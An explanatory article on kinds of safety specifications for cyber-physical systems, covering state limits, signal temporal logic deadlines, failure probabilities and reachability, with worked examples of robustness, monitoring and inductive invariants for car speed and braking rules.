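# Types of safety specification, from limits on a single state to temporal, probabilistic and reachability requirements

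## What a safety specification is and how one is checked

A safety specification is a precise statement of which behaviours of a system are acceptable. Engineers write them for cars, aircraft, trains and the software that controls them, and testers and regulators use them to decide whether a design is fit for service. In industry, most specifications are still written in careful prose. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) reports that formal specifications, which are written in a mathematical language, have largely been limited to systems whose malfunction would have unacceptable consequences, and that practitioners tend to find the logical notation counter-intuitive. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, prefer formal specifications because they are less ambiguous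 and a program can evaluate them against data.

Four types of specification come up again and again. One way of ranking them by complexity runs down this table from top to bottom.

| Type | Example | What decides compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Point-wise state constraint | The car never goes faster than 50 km/h. | Each state, taken alone |
| Temporal requirement | After an obstacle appears, the car stops within four seconds. | A stretch of a run |
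| Bound on failure probability | At most one flight hour in a billion brings a catastrophic failure. | The chance of failure over all runs |
| Reachability constraint | No gust or sensor error within the stated limits can bring the two aircraft into the forbidden region around each other. | Every state the system can get into |

### Systems, disturbances and runs

Corso and colleagues define the problem in terms of a system, its environment and a safety property, which they write $\psi$. For a car with automatic braking, the system is the braking software, and the environment is the rest of the scene, including the road, the other traffic and a pedestrian near the kerb. A state, $s_t$, is a snapshot of the scene at time $t$. It must include the pedestrian's position as well as the car's, because a rule such as "the car shall not hit a pedestrian" depends on both. A run, also called a trajectory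 or a trace, is a sequence of states, $\mathbf{s} = [s_1, \ldots, s_t]$.

A disturbance is anything outside the system's control that affects a run, such as glare on the camera, a patch of ice or a pedestrian who turns back halfway. Corso and colleagues hold the system and the environment fixed, so that only the disturbances can change the outcome. A function $f$, usually a simulator, turns each sequence of disturbances $\mathbf{x}$ into one run, $\mathbf{s} = f(\mathbf{x})$. A probability density $p(\mathbf{x})$ describes how likely each sequence is. Engineers build this density from expert knowledge or learn it from data, and any probability they later report depends on it.

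In this set-up, a specification $\psi$ is the set of acceptable runs, so a run $\mathbf{s}$ complies if $\mathbf{s} \in \psi$ and fails if $\mathbf{s} \notin \psi$. For example, suppose a car can travel at 0, 40 or 80 km/h and a run consists of its speeds at three moments. There are 27 possible runs. A limit of 50 km/h permits two speeds at each moment, so it accepts $2^3 = 8$ runs. A rule that the car must stand still at one or more of the three moments accepts 19, because only the eight runs made up of 40s and 80s break it. Seven runs satisfy both rules, since one of the eight runs within the limit has the car travelling at 40 km/h throughout.

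The general form appears in *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2025). If $X$ is the set of all states and a run has $N+1$ moments, a specification is a subset of $X^{N+1}$. Staying inside a permitted set $\Gamma$ the whole time is the subset $\Gamma^{N+1}$. Reaching $\Gamma$ at some moment is the union

$$\bigcup_{j=0}^{N} X^j \times \Gamma \times X^{N-j},$$

in which $j$ picks out the moment of arrival and the other moments are free. Requirements that combine the two, such as a drive from A to B that must arrive and must hit nothing on the way, are so common that they have a name of their own, "reach-avoid".

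A bound on failure probability does not fit this pattern, because no single run can violate it. Neither one crash nor ten years without one would settle whether the probability is at most one in a billion. Lecture notes from QEST, a conference on the quantitative evaluation of systems, use the notation $P_{\geq\theta}(\varphi)$ for such a requirement, where $\varphi$ is a property of single runs and $\theta$ is the minimum probability with which it must hold. A probabilistic specification therefore needs a specification of one of the other types to define which runs count as failures.

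The reachability constraint has the same logical form as the speed limit, although it looks like the most elaborate row of the table. RWTH Aachen's *Safety and Liveness Properties*, a lecture on model checking, defines an invariant as a condition that holds at every step of every run, and notes that this is equivalent to the condition holding in every reachable state. "Never above 50" and "never inside the forbidden region" are both invariants, but people usually apply the first to a single drive, as a police camera does, and the second to every drive that could happen. Lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania distinguish these two kinds of claim. A behaviour satisfies a property if it is in the set of behaviours that the property allows, whereas a system satisfies the property only if all its behaviours do.

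### Five jobs that go by the name of validation

People use "validating" for at least five different jobs, and it is easy to claim the result of one after doing another.

The least demanding check is to judge a single recorded run. A program called a monitor reads the log of a drive and reports whether $\mathbf{s} \in \psi$. Many monitors also return the robustness, which measures how far the run is from breaking the rule. This check doesn't require a model of the car, but its result applies only to that drive.

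Falsification is the search for a run that fails, also called a counterexample. Corso and colleagues write the task as finding

$$\mathbf{x} \quad \text{s.t.} \quad f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi,$$

that is, a sequence of disturbances whose run falls outside the acceptable set. Trying disturbances at random is the naive method, and it can take hopelessly long when failures are rare. Testers therefore steer the search with a cost function that drops as the run becomes more dangerous. For collision avoidance the usual choice is the smallest distance between the two vehicles. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that the system always complies. But it may be a freak, a chain of faults so improbable that no one would redesign a car over it. Most-likely failure analysis asks for more:

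$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{x}\,:\, f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi} \; p(\mathbf{x}).$$

Of all the disturbance sequences that lead to failure, the tester now wants the one with the highest likelihood.

A certifying authority will often want to know how frequently runs fail, which is a job of estimation. The failure probability is

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}\right],$$

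where the indicator $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 for a failing run and 0 for any other, and the average runs over disturbances drawn from $p(\mathbf{x})$.

The three answers can differ widely. Suppose a braking system reads its sensor three times, each reading drops out independently with probability 0.1, and the car hits the pedestrian whenever two consecutive readings drop out. Three of the eight possible sequences end in a collision: the first two readings lost, the last two lost, or all three lost. Falsification can stop once it finds any of these, even the loss of all three, which has a probability of only 0.001. Most-likely failure analysis returns one of the two collision sequences with exactly two losses, each of which has probability $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.009$. The failure probability is the sum over all three collision sequences, 0.019.

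To prove that no failing run exists, rather than just fail to find one, one must show that $f(\mathbf{x}) \in \psi$ for every allowed $\mathbf{x}$. For a system with finitely many states, a lecture from the University of Illinois (2026) describes a simple procedure that draws each state as a point and each possible transition as an arrow, then follows every path from the starting states by depth-first search. The system is safe if no path reaches the unsafe set $U$. The lecture adds that enumerating all the paths may not scale to large graphs. A system with real-valued speeds and positions has infinitely many states, which cannot be enumerated, so the proof must instead show that the reachable set and $U$ have no state in common.

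The meaning of "safe" in a test report depends on which of these tasks was carried out. Corso and colleagues call a system safe if adequate exploration of the disturbances has found no failure, or if the estimated failure probability is below an acceptable threshold. Their survey does not cover proof. Both criteria are reasonable for a system too complex to analyse, but a system can meet either one and still fail in some run.

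The fifth job is to check that the written rule expresses what its writers intended, which none of the formulas above can do. Sogokon and colleagues describe an attempt by Webster and co-workers to show that the control system of an unmanned aircraft obeys the *Rules of the Air*, a British regulation of some 15,000 words. The team formalised three passages, one of which requires two aircraft approaching head-on, with danger of collision, to turn right. Somebody had to decide what "danger of collision" means before a computer could check anything. The result depends on that decision and on how accurately the mathematical model represents the real aircraft.

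A rule can be unambiguous and still fail to serve its purpose. Engineers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, turned the duty of "reasonable care" on the road into a set of mathematically exact rules. Critics objected that the rules only keep the car from causing accidents, not from being involved in them. A car could pass every check against such rules and still have a collision that the public would have wanted it to avoid. *Specification Engineering*, from a seminar at the German research centre Schloss Dagstuhl, treats debugging and repairing specifications as an open research problem in its own right.

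### Verification, validation and access to the system's internals

Textbooks often distinguish verification ("Are we building the product right?") from validation ("Are we building the right product?"). Verification compares the product with its specification, while validation compares the product, or the specification itself, with what people need. Corso and colleagues similarly define verification as proof that a system meets its requirements, and validation as the process of making sure that it fulfils its purpose in the environment where it will operate. But they use "safety validation" to mean searching simulated environments for violations of a written property, which many engineers would call verification. Harvey Mudd College's course slides, *Software Validation and Testing*, note that the terminology is not standardised, so it is safer to describe the check being done than to rely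 on either word.

The kinds of checking a tester can do depend on how much of the system they can see. White-box methods use knowledge of the internals, such as source code, equations of motion or the weights of a neural network. They include model checking, which exhaustively searches a mathematical model, and automated theorem proving. Both can find a failure if the model has one and prove its absence if it has none, but they often scale badly because they have to account for every possible execution. Black-box methods use only the system's inputs and outputs, and they work on almost anything that runs in a simulator. They ordinarily cannot prove that a system has no failures, since covering every case might take a prohibitive or infinite number of samples.

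Corso and colleagues call a system a black box when its model is unknown or too complex to reason about. They give neural networks as an example of the second case. Analysts can prove properties of a small network from its weights, but a network with millions or billions of parameters is generally too large for that, even for owners who can read every parameter.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists use "safety" in a narrower sense than engineers do. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) informally describes a safety property as one stipulating that some "bad thing" does not happen during execution, and a liveness property as one stipulating that something good eventually does. More precisely, a property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite opening stretch, called a "bad prefix", whose every continuation also violates it. For example,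 once a car has done 60 in a 50 zone, nothing it does later removes the violation. *Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019) defines a property as a liveness property if every finite run can be extended into one that satisfies it. "The car eventually stops" is a liveness property. However long the car has been moving, it might still stop, so no test of finite length can refute the requirement.

This is the reason that Corso and colleagues concentrate on safety properties, for which a concrete counterexample can exist. It also explains a classification of theirs that looks wrong at first sight. Among their examples of safety properties is

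$$\Diamond_{[0,100]}(d_{\text{goal}} < 10),$$

where $\Diamond$ is read "eventually" and the subscript gives the time window: at some point in the next 100 seconds, the distance to the goal falls below 10 feet. That sounds like a good thing that has to happen. With the deadline attached, though, a log of 100 seconds without an arrival settles the matter for ever, and the log is a bad prefix. Take the deadline away and the requirement becomes liveness.

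Many requirements combine safety and liveness. For example, a broken-down car may be required to keep its hazard lights on until it reaches the hard shoulder. The lights must not go off early, which is safety, and the car must eventually get there, which is liveness. Every property of single runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, by a theorem that Tripakis credits to Alpern and Schneider, among others. The theorem does not cover probability bounds, since they are not properties of single runs.

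In engineering practice, a "safety specification" may include liveness requirements as well as safety properties in the formal sense. Sogokon and colleagues point out that safety-critical requirements in practice include eventually reaching a target state, stability and the absence of oscillations, as well as strict deadlines. One of their cases is an oil-well drill whose pipes are damaged when the bit repeatedly sticks and comes loose.

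### Where the ranking comes from

The table runs from state limits through temporal rules and probabilities to reachable sets, but the literature most likely to contain a theorem justifying this order has none. Corso and colleagues introduce specifications through temporal logic. They order tasks, from falsification to finding the most likely failure to estimating the probability of failure, but do not rank specifications by type.

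The plan of *Algorithms for Validation* (2026), a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz, Corso and Moss that MIT Press has announced for November, matches the full order most closely. According to Penguin Random House's description, the book begins with formulating validation problems, moves on to falsification and estimating failure probability by sampling, and then covers formal methods, starting with reachability analysis. The catalogue entry for Stanford University's *Validation of Safety Critical Systems* gives the same progression. So does a JuliaCon talk based on the book, *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems* (2025), which applies every stage to one example of two aircraft on a collision course. These sources are hardly independent, since Kochenderfer and Corso wrote both the survey at Stanford and the book, and the speaker was a doctoral student in a Stanford laboratory.

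Other papers arrange these types differently. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) presents separate templates for probabilistic, temporal and reachability requirements side by side, with probabilistic requirements before temporal ones. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) comes closer to ranking them. It starts from a fixed set of permitted states and treats temporal logic, in which constraints switch on and off during a run, and probabilistic guarantees as richer alternatives. This comparison concerns what each formalism can express, not how hard the resulting requirements are to check.

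The ranking is best treated as an order for teaching methods. A course can sensibly begin with simulation, which needs little mathematics, and finish with reachable sets, which need much more. Treating the ranking as a scale of specifications confuses the specification with the way it is checked, because almost any specification can be used in any kind of check. A tester can monitor a plain speed limit on one drive, search for a drive that breaks it, estimate how often drives break it, or try to prove that none ever will.

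## A speed limit as a constraint on every state

A speed limit is one of the simplest safety rules. A standard example is AT1, which requires a simulated car to stay at or below 120 mph for the first 20 seconds of a drive. It is one of the requirements in ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition in which research groups run their checking tools on shared models.

Hoxha, Abbas and Fainekos (2015) proposed the car as a benchmark in *Benchmarks for Temporal Logic Requirements for Automotive Systems*. They adapted it from a demonstration model of an automatic transmission by MathWorks, the maker of the simulation program Simulink. The model's two inputs are the throttle, which runs from 0 (closed) to 100 (fully open), and the brake, which runs from 0 to 325 in the competition. Its outputs are the car's speed, the engine's speed and the gear, from first to fourth. The car always starts at rest and nothing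 in the model is random, so the throttle and brake signals determine the whole run. They are treated as disturbances because the driver controls them and the transmission does not.

Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, use AT1 as their running example. In signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for rules about real-valued signals and time windows, it is

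$$\Box_{[0,20]}\,(v \leq 120),$$

where $v$ is the speed and the box means "always".

The time window makes AT1 slightly more than a plain speed limit, because a speed of 125 breaks the rule at 19 seconds but not at 21. A tester can still judge each state alone, as long as the state includes the clock. A state is then acceptable if $t > 20$ or $v \leq 120$.

### Robustness as a margin

At a single moment the margin is $120 - v(t)$, so a car doing 90 has 30 mph in hand. Since "always" requires every moment in the window to comply, the moment with the smallest margin decides the result. The robustness of a run is therefore

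$$\rho = \inf_{t \in [0,20]} \bigl(120 - v(t)\bigr) = 120 - \sup_{t \in [0,20]} v(t),$$

in which inf and sup stand for the smallest and largest values over the window. The two expressions are equal because the margin is smallest when the speed is highest. In words, the robustness of AT1 is 120 minus the peak speed. A positive value means that the run complies, a negative value means that it fails, and the size is in miles per hour.

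Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, proposed this kind of graded interpretation for metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL. Peltomäki and Porres (2025), in *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models*, keep only part of the scale. They rescale robustness to lie between 0 and 1 and give every failing run a 0. This is enough for a search that stops at the first failure, but it doesn't show whether the car was 1 mph or 50 mph over the limit.

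Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compare two 50-second runs of the car. They set the throttle at seven evenly spaced moments and the brake at three, and interpolate in between. The brake stays at zero in both runs. In the first run, the throttle is fully open at the first three moments, the last at about 16.7 seconds, and closed at the other four. The car reaches 119.58 mph at 20 seconds, so its robustness is about +0.42. In the second run, the throttle is fully open throughout, and the car reaches 120.21 mph at 20 seconds. Its robustness is about −0.21, so this run is a counterexample.

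The first car satisfies AT1 even though it exceeds 120 just after the window closes. Requiring the car to stay below 120 at all times would take a different formula, and checking AT1 would not show that one is needed.

Even with the throttle wide open and no braking, the car is only 0.21 mph over the limit when the window closes, so few inputs can break the rule. *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) uses the same limit with a 30-second window and reports that simple hill-climbing breaks it easily, with full throttle and no brake. Ten more seconds make the violation much easier to find, although the two formulas differ by a single number. (Tools also differ widely in how many simulations they need to break AT1.)

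### Judging a run from samples

Checking a recorded run against AT1 takes one comparison per sample and no memory of earlier samples. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) says that ARCH-COMP uses a sample every 0.01 seconds, so the 20-second window holds 2,001 samples. A monitor can stop and report a failure at the first speed above 120. To report the robustness too, it has to store one number, the highest speed so far. For comparison, *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) shows that a formula requiring one condition to hold at some moment and another to hold then or later needs two stored numbers.

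A log does not record what happens between samples. *Monitoring Diameters of Causal Communication Graph with Spatio-Temporal Logic* (2026) follows the usual practice of treating the signal as constant from one sample to the next, which it describes as reasonable if the samples are frequent and the system does not change too wildly. For a speed limit, the required sampling frequency can be calculated from how fast the speed can change. If the speed changes by at most $L$ mph per second and the samples are $\Delta$ seconds apart, with one at each end of the window, every moment is within $\Delta/2$ seconds of a sample. The true peak is therefore at most $L\Delta/2$ mph above the highest recorded speed.

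In the first of the two runs, the car goes from rest to 82.5 mph in 8.3 seconds, an average of about 10 mph per second. We take $L = 20$ to allow for harder bursts of acceleration. With samples every 0.01 seconds, the speed could then exceed the highest sample by at most 0.1 mph. That is less than the margin of 0.42 mph, so the car complied between samples too. With one sample a second, the possible error would be 10 mph, and the log could not show whether the car complied. Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robust Sampling for MITL Specifications*, develop the same idea for a family of timed formulas. If the signal meets certain conditions and its samples satisfy the formula with enough margin, the continuous signal satisfies it too.

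Gaps in the log can make a monitor miss violations of a speed limit, but they cannot make it report false ones. The log may miss a peak, but any accurately recorded speed above 120 is a violation. For a rule that something must happen at some point, gaps can make the monitor report false violations, because the log may miss the moment when it happened. This happened in the 2025 competition, where Khandait and colleagues could not confirm some of the violations reported by FalCAuN, a tool that ignores behaviour between observed points. They give "eventually" formulas as an example of where its method fails.

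Sensor error can make a run that broke the limit appear to satisfy it, or the reverse. If every reading is within $e$ of the true speed, the highest reading is within $e$ of the true peak, so the robustness is off by at most $e$. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) states the general inequality behind this, $|\inf f - \inf g| \leq \sup |f - g|$. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) extends the result to STL formulas in general, provided that a small change in the state causes a proportionately small change in each basic condition.

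Suppose that a sensor happened to record both runs exactly, but the tester knows only how accurate the sensor is. The possible robustness values would be:

| Sensor accuracy | Throttle closed after the third setting | Full throttle throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | +0.42, complies | −0.21, fails |
| Within 0.2 mph | +0.22 to +0.62, complies | −0.41 to −0.01, fails |
| Within 0.5 mph | −0.08 to +0.92, undecided | −0.71 to +0.29, undecided |

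Rounding can distort the result as much as a poor sensor. In a log kept in whole miles per hour, both cars peak at 120. Both would satisfy the formula above, which has $v \leq 120$, but fail the competition's official version of AT1, which has $v < 120$. *Robustness Analysis for Value-Freezing Signal Temporal Logic* (2013) warns that a robustness of exactly zero does not show whether the formula holds. The competition had a similar problem with another model, whose throttle angle had to stay below 61.2 degrees. The export file rounded some permitted angles up to 61.2, and the checking program rejected them as invalid.

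For AT1 the ranges in the table are as narrow as the sensor allows, but with compound formulas the same method can leave a verdict open that the data settle. The condition "$v \leq 120$ or $v \geq 120$" is true at every speed, yet its robustness at 120 mph is zero, so any sensor error makes the result look uncertain. *Efficient Runtime Verification of Real-Time Systems under Parametric Communication Delays* (2024) describes this weakness and also models clock error as an unknown constant delay plus a jitter that varies between readings. For the first car, a log that stamped each reading a few tenths of a second too early could turn a compliant run into a violation. The car gained about 3.2 mph per second on average between 8.3 and 20 seconds, and at that rate it would use up its margin in 0.13 seconds, or somewhat longer with the throttle closing.

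### Proving a limit for every run

A proof has to cover every possible run, not just the recorded ones. Nobody can prove AT1, because the full-throttle run violates it. A higher limit might hold, and Hoxha and colleagues suggest thresholds of up to 200 mph, so that the same model can be used for proof problems as well as searches for violations. They call one of their requirements, a joint bound on the speeds of the car and the engine, a "simple invariant". Yet in 2015 they knew of no algorithm that could verify their requirements on this model, which has only 69 blocks and two continuous state variables. They attribute this to its nonlinear equations, its look-up tables, and gear changes that depend on the state, the inputs and the elapsed time.

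The standard way to prove that a rule holds in every reachable state is to find an inductive invariant. This is a condition $I$ on single states that meets three requirements:

1. Every starting state satisfies $I$.
2. If a state satisfies $I$, so does every state that can follow it in one step, whatever the disturbance.
3. Every state that satisfies $I$ also satisfies the rule.

The first requirement ensures that the first state of any run satisfies $I$. The second ensures that if a state satisfies $I$, the next one does too, so every state in the run satisfies $I$. By the third, no state in the run breaks the rule. This argument covers runs of any length without simulation.

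A much simpler car shows how this works. Let its speed after each step be

$$v' = 0.9v + 10 + w, \qquad |w| \leq 1.$$

At each step, the car keeps nine tenths of its speed, gains 10 mph from the engine, and gains or loses up to 1 mph from wind and slope ($w$). It starts at rest, and the rule is $v \leq 120$. The rule itself can serve as $I$. The first requirement holds because a car at rest satisfies $I$. For the second, the next speed is highest when $v$ and $w$ are at their maximums, which gives $0.9 \times 120 + 10 + 1 = 119$, so a car at or below 120 mph never exceeds it. The third is trivial because $I$ and the rule are the same.

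The proof would still work if the wind and slope together added as much as 2 mph at each step. But it holds only for this model, so a real car on a steeper hill could break the limit.

A limit of 105 fails the second requirement, because $0.9 \times 105 + 11 = 105.5$. The car can in fact break this limit. If $w = 1$ at every step, its speed after $n$ steps from rest is $110(1 - 0.9^n)$, which first exceeds 105 at step 30.

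### When the rule is too weak to prove itself

A failed check does not always mean that the system is unsafe. The rule $d \geq 0$, where $d$ is the gap in metres to the car ahead, is as easy to state and to check with a monitor as a speed limit. Suppose that the car ahead is stationary and that our car can brake at $b = 6$ m/s². If our car is 1 m behind and travelling at 20 m/s, it satisfies the rule but is already certain to crash. The second requirement applies to every state that satisfies $I$, including states that the car never reaches, so the rule is not inductive even if the controller always brakes in time to avoid such states.

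The remedy is to replace the rule with a stronger condition that excludes the hopeless states. A car braking at $b$ from speed $v$ stops after $v/b$ seconds at an average speed of $v/2$, so it travels $v^2/(2b)$. The stronger condition is

$$d \geq \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

At 20 m/s this requires a gap of $400/12 \approx 33.3$ m. A car that starts with enough room meets the first requirement. The third holds because a stopping distance cannot be negative. The second holds while the car brakes at $b$, because the gap changes at rate $-v$ and the stopping distance changes at rate $v \cdot (-b)/b = -v$. The difference between them stays constant, so the condition remains true until the car stops. The proof requires the controller to brake fully as soon as the gap equals the stopping distance, but the driver can do anything before that point.

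A real controller makes decisions at intervals, so it has to start braking at a larger gap. If it decides every half second and the car holds 20 m/s in between, the car covers 10 m before the next decision. The controller must then start braking whenever the gap is below 43.3 m, although the safety condition still requires only 33.3 m. If the car ahead is moving, the condition must also include that car's speed and how hard it can brake. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan, in *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe adaptive cruise control with noisy sensors and a car ahead that can change its acceleration at any time.

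A rule that is simple to state can therefore need a more complicated condition to prove it. The original rule restricts only the gap, but the condition that proves it combines the gap, the speed and the braking strength. That condition also depends on what the controller does, which the rule does not specify.

A time window can have the same effect on a speed limit. The simple car above stays below 105 mph for its first 29 steps, but "$v \leq 105$" cannot prove this because it fails the second requirement. A limit that rises with the step count can prove it. If $v \leq 110(1 - 0.9^n)$ at step $n$, multiplying the limit by 0.9 and adding 11 gives $110(1 - 0.9^{n+1})$, which is the limit for the next step. At step 29 this limit is only 104.8. AT1 also has a time window, so a proof of a similar rule for a slower car might need a limit that rises with the clock.

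A system that changes continuously has no next step, so the second requirement becomes a condition on rates of change. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan describe one version, the barrier certificate. This is a smooth function $B$ of the state that is zero or negative in every starting state, positive in every unsafe state, and decreasing wherever it equals zero. $B$ therefore never becomes positive during a run, and the system never reaches an unsafe state. For a speed limit the obvious choice is $B = v - 120$, which requires the car to be slowing down whenever its speed is exactly 120. The benchmark car fails this test because at full throttle it is still gaining speed as it passes 120.

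Checking a proposed condition can be routine, but finding one often takes human insight. Sum-of-squares programming can search for a barrier certificate automatically when the system's equations are polynomials. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan report that the problem of finding one remains open for nonlinear systems in general.

One method uses simulation to look for invariants. An analyst chooses a polynomial with unknown coefficients and simulates some runs. Each pair of successive states constrains the coefficients, because the polynomial has to decrease along the run. A linear-programming solver finds coefficients that fit, and a second solver searches the state space for a point where the polynomial fails. If it finds one, the analyst adds that point to the starting states and repeats. If the solver shows that no such point exists, the region where the polynomial stays below a fixed value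 is an invariant. The main alternative is to compute the reachable set directly, which avoids guessing a condition but can become imprecise for strongly nonlinear systems.

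## Stopping within a deadline as a requirement on a stretch of time

A single snapshot of speeds and positions can't show whether a car has broken the rule "whenever the car detects a pedestrian ahead, it stops within 4 seconds". A car doing 15 m/s with a pedestrian in view may have detected her just now or ten seconds ago, and the snapshot looks the same in both cases. A monitor has to follow the run from the detection until the car stops or the 4 seconds run out.

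In STL the rule is

$$\Box\bigl(p \Rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,4]}\,(v < 0.1)\bigr),$$

where $p$ is true while the car detects a pedestrian ahead and $v$ is its speed in metres per second. The diamond ("eventually") covers the next 4 seconds, and the box ("always") applies the rule at every moment of the run, so each moment of detection opens its own window.

The formula counts any speed below 0.1 m/s as stopped, because a simulated car whose speed decayed toward zero without reaching it would otherwise never count as stopped. Fainekos and Pappas point out that these logics cannot express that a signal approaches a value it never reaches. For example, the signal $e^{-t}$ gets arbitrarily close to zero, but "eventually at or below zero" is false of it.

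### The language and its robustness

STL formulas start from inequalities on the state, which Corso and colleagues write as $f(s) \geq 0$. For the stopped car, $f$ is $0.1 - v$. Using a strict inequality instead would matter only when $f$ is exactly zero. Larger formulas are built with "not" ($\neg$), "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$) and "until" ($\mathcal{U}$). The formula $\varphi_1\,\mathcal{U}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2$ requires $\varphi_2$ to hold at some moment between $a$ and $b$ seconds from now, and $\varphi_1$ to hold continuously up to that moment. "Eventually" is the special case of "until" in which $\varphi_1$ is always true, and "always $\varphi$" means "not eventually not $\varphi$".

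The robustness of a formula at time $t$ follows the same construction:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\rho(f(s)\geq 0,\,t) &= f(s_t)\\
\rho(\neg\varphi,\,t) &= -\rho(\varphi,\,t)\\
\rho(\varphi_1\wedge\varphi_2,\,t) &= \min\bigl(\rho(\varphi_1,t),\,\rho(\varphi_2,t)\bigr)\\
\rho(\varphi_1\vee\varphi_2,\,t) &= \max\bigl(\rho(\varphi_1,t),\,\rho(\varphi_2,t)\bigr)\\
\rho(\Diamond_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\,t) &= \sup_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,\,t')\\
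\rho(\Box_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\,t) &= \inf_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,\,t')\\
\rho(\varphi_1\,\mathcal{U}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2,\,t) &= \sup_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\min\Bigl(\rho(\varphi_2,t'),\ \inf_{t''\in[t,\,t')}\rho(\varphi_1,t'')\Bigr)
\end{aligned}
$$

The score for "eventually" is the score at the best moment in the window, because one good moment is enough. For "until", each possible moment of arrival $t'$ gets the lower of two scores, which are how well $\varphi_2$ holds on arrival and how well $\varphi_1$ held at its weakest point on the way. The score for "until" is the highest of these results over all arrivals. Authors differ over whether the end points count, and Fainekos and Pappas list three versions of "until".

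They prove that the resulting number is never larger than the true margin. If a run has robustness $\varepsilon > 0$, any other run that stays less than $\varepsilon$ away from it at every moment also satisfies the formula. Their opening example has the same form as the braking rule: if a signal drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units. They plot two signals that comply, then show that adding a little noise to the one that barely complies makes it violate the rule.

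The detection $p$ is either true or false, so it has no natural margin. A common convention gives it a robustness of $+\infty$ when true and $-\infty$ when false. Since "$p \Rightarrow \varphi$" means "not $p$, or $\varphi$", the robustness of the implication is that of $\varphi$ during a detection and $+\infty$ otherwise.

### Two stops from 15 m/s

Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s detects a pedestrian at time 0, keeps her in view, and starts braking at 0.5 s. Braking at 6 m/s² takes another $15/6 = 2.5$ s, so the car stops at 3.0 s. From then until the end of the window, $v = 0$ and $0.1 - v$ is at its largest, so the robustness is +0.1.

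If the car brakes at only 4 m/s², it needs 3.75 s to stop after the delay, so it stops at 4.25 s. At the deadline it has been braking for 3.5 s and is still moving at $15 - 4 \times 3.5 = 1$ m/s. That is the lowest speed in the window, so the robustness is $0.1 - 1 = -0.9$. Later detection times have later deadlines and give higher scores, but the box operator takes the lowest score.

No car can score higher than +0.1, because no speed is lower than zero. A speed sensor with an error of up to 0.2 m/s could therefore never confirm a stop. The threshold for "stopped" has to be larger than the sensor's error.

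With "until", the rule can also cover where the car stops. Let $d$ be the gap to the pedestrian in metres, and require after a detection that

$$(d > 2)\;\mathcal{U}_{[0,4]}\;(v < 0.1),$$

so that the car keeps more than 2 m away until it has stopped. Suppose that the pedestrian stands 36 m ahead when the car detects her. The car braking at 6 m/s² travels 26.25 m and stops with 9.75 m to spare, and its score is still +0.1, the smaller of its two margins. The car braking at 4 m/s² scores −1.36. That value comes from a moment about 3.9 s into the run, when the car is going 1.36 m/s too fast to count as stopped and is also 1.36 m too close.

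This figure compares a speed with a distance and depends on their units. If the log gave the gap in kilometres, the shortfall in distance would be a few thousandths and the robustness would become −0.9, even though the drive was the same. Corso and colleagues warn that variables with large values can dominate the robustness. Rescaling helps but requires the variables' ranges, which a tester may not know in advance.

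### Robustness in time

The car that stopped a second early scored only +0.1, and one that stopped a hundredth of a second before the deadline would score the same. This makes falsification harder. A search that looks for failures by moving toward lower robustness gets the same value for every car that stops in time, so it can't use that value to find the cars that nearly missed the deadline.

Measuring the margin in seconds solves this problem. Robustness in time is how far the speed signal could shift along the time axis before the verdict changed. The shift is later for a run that complies and earlier for one that fails. For compound formulas, one scores each inequality by how long it keeps its truth value and combines the scores with the same minimum and maximum as before.

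| Braking | Speed falls below 0.1 m/s at | Robustness | Robustness in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 2.98 s | +0.1 m/s | +1.02 s |
| 4.3 m/s² | 3.97 s | +0.1 m/s | +0.03 s |
| 4 m/s² | 4.23 s | −0.9 m/s | −0.23 s |

Robustness in time can also fail to show how close a car came to complying. A car that slows to 0.2 m/s and keeps rolling at that speed forever misses the speed threshold by 0.1 m/s, but no shift in time would make it comply, so its score in seconds is $-\infty$. Testers who want to rank failures by severity may need both the score in speed and the score in time.

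### A clock turns the deadline into a limit

The deadline becomes a limit on single states if the state includes a clock. The clock starts from zero when the moving car detects a pedestrian, unless it is already running. It switches off when the speed falls below 0.1 m/s. The clock must always stay below 4 seconds, a requirement with the same form as a speed limit.

The monitor needs only one clock, however many detections there are. A stop satisfies the requirement for every pending detection, and the earliest of these has the nearest deadline, so a car that meets that deadline meets them all. The only case that needs care is a stop at exactly 4 seconds, when the monitor must switch the clock off before reading it.

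For the two cars above, the clock peaks at 2.98 s and 4.23 s. Subtracting each peak from the 4 s deadline gives a robustness in time of +1.02 s and −0.23 s. This is the same calculation as for the speed limit, with the highest clock reading in place of the highest speed.

As with the speed limit, we can prove this by finding an inductive invariant, but the invariant must now relate the speed to the clock. For a car that starts at 15 m/s or less and brakes at 6 m/s² after half a second, the invariant is $v \leq 15 - 6(c - 0.5)$ once the clock reading $c$ has passed 0.5. The right-hand side reaches zero at $c = 3$, so the clock must have switched off by then.

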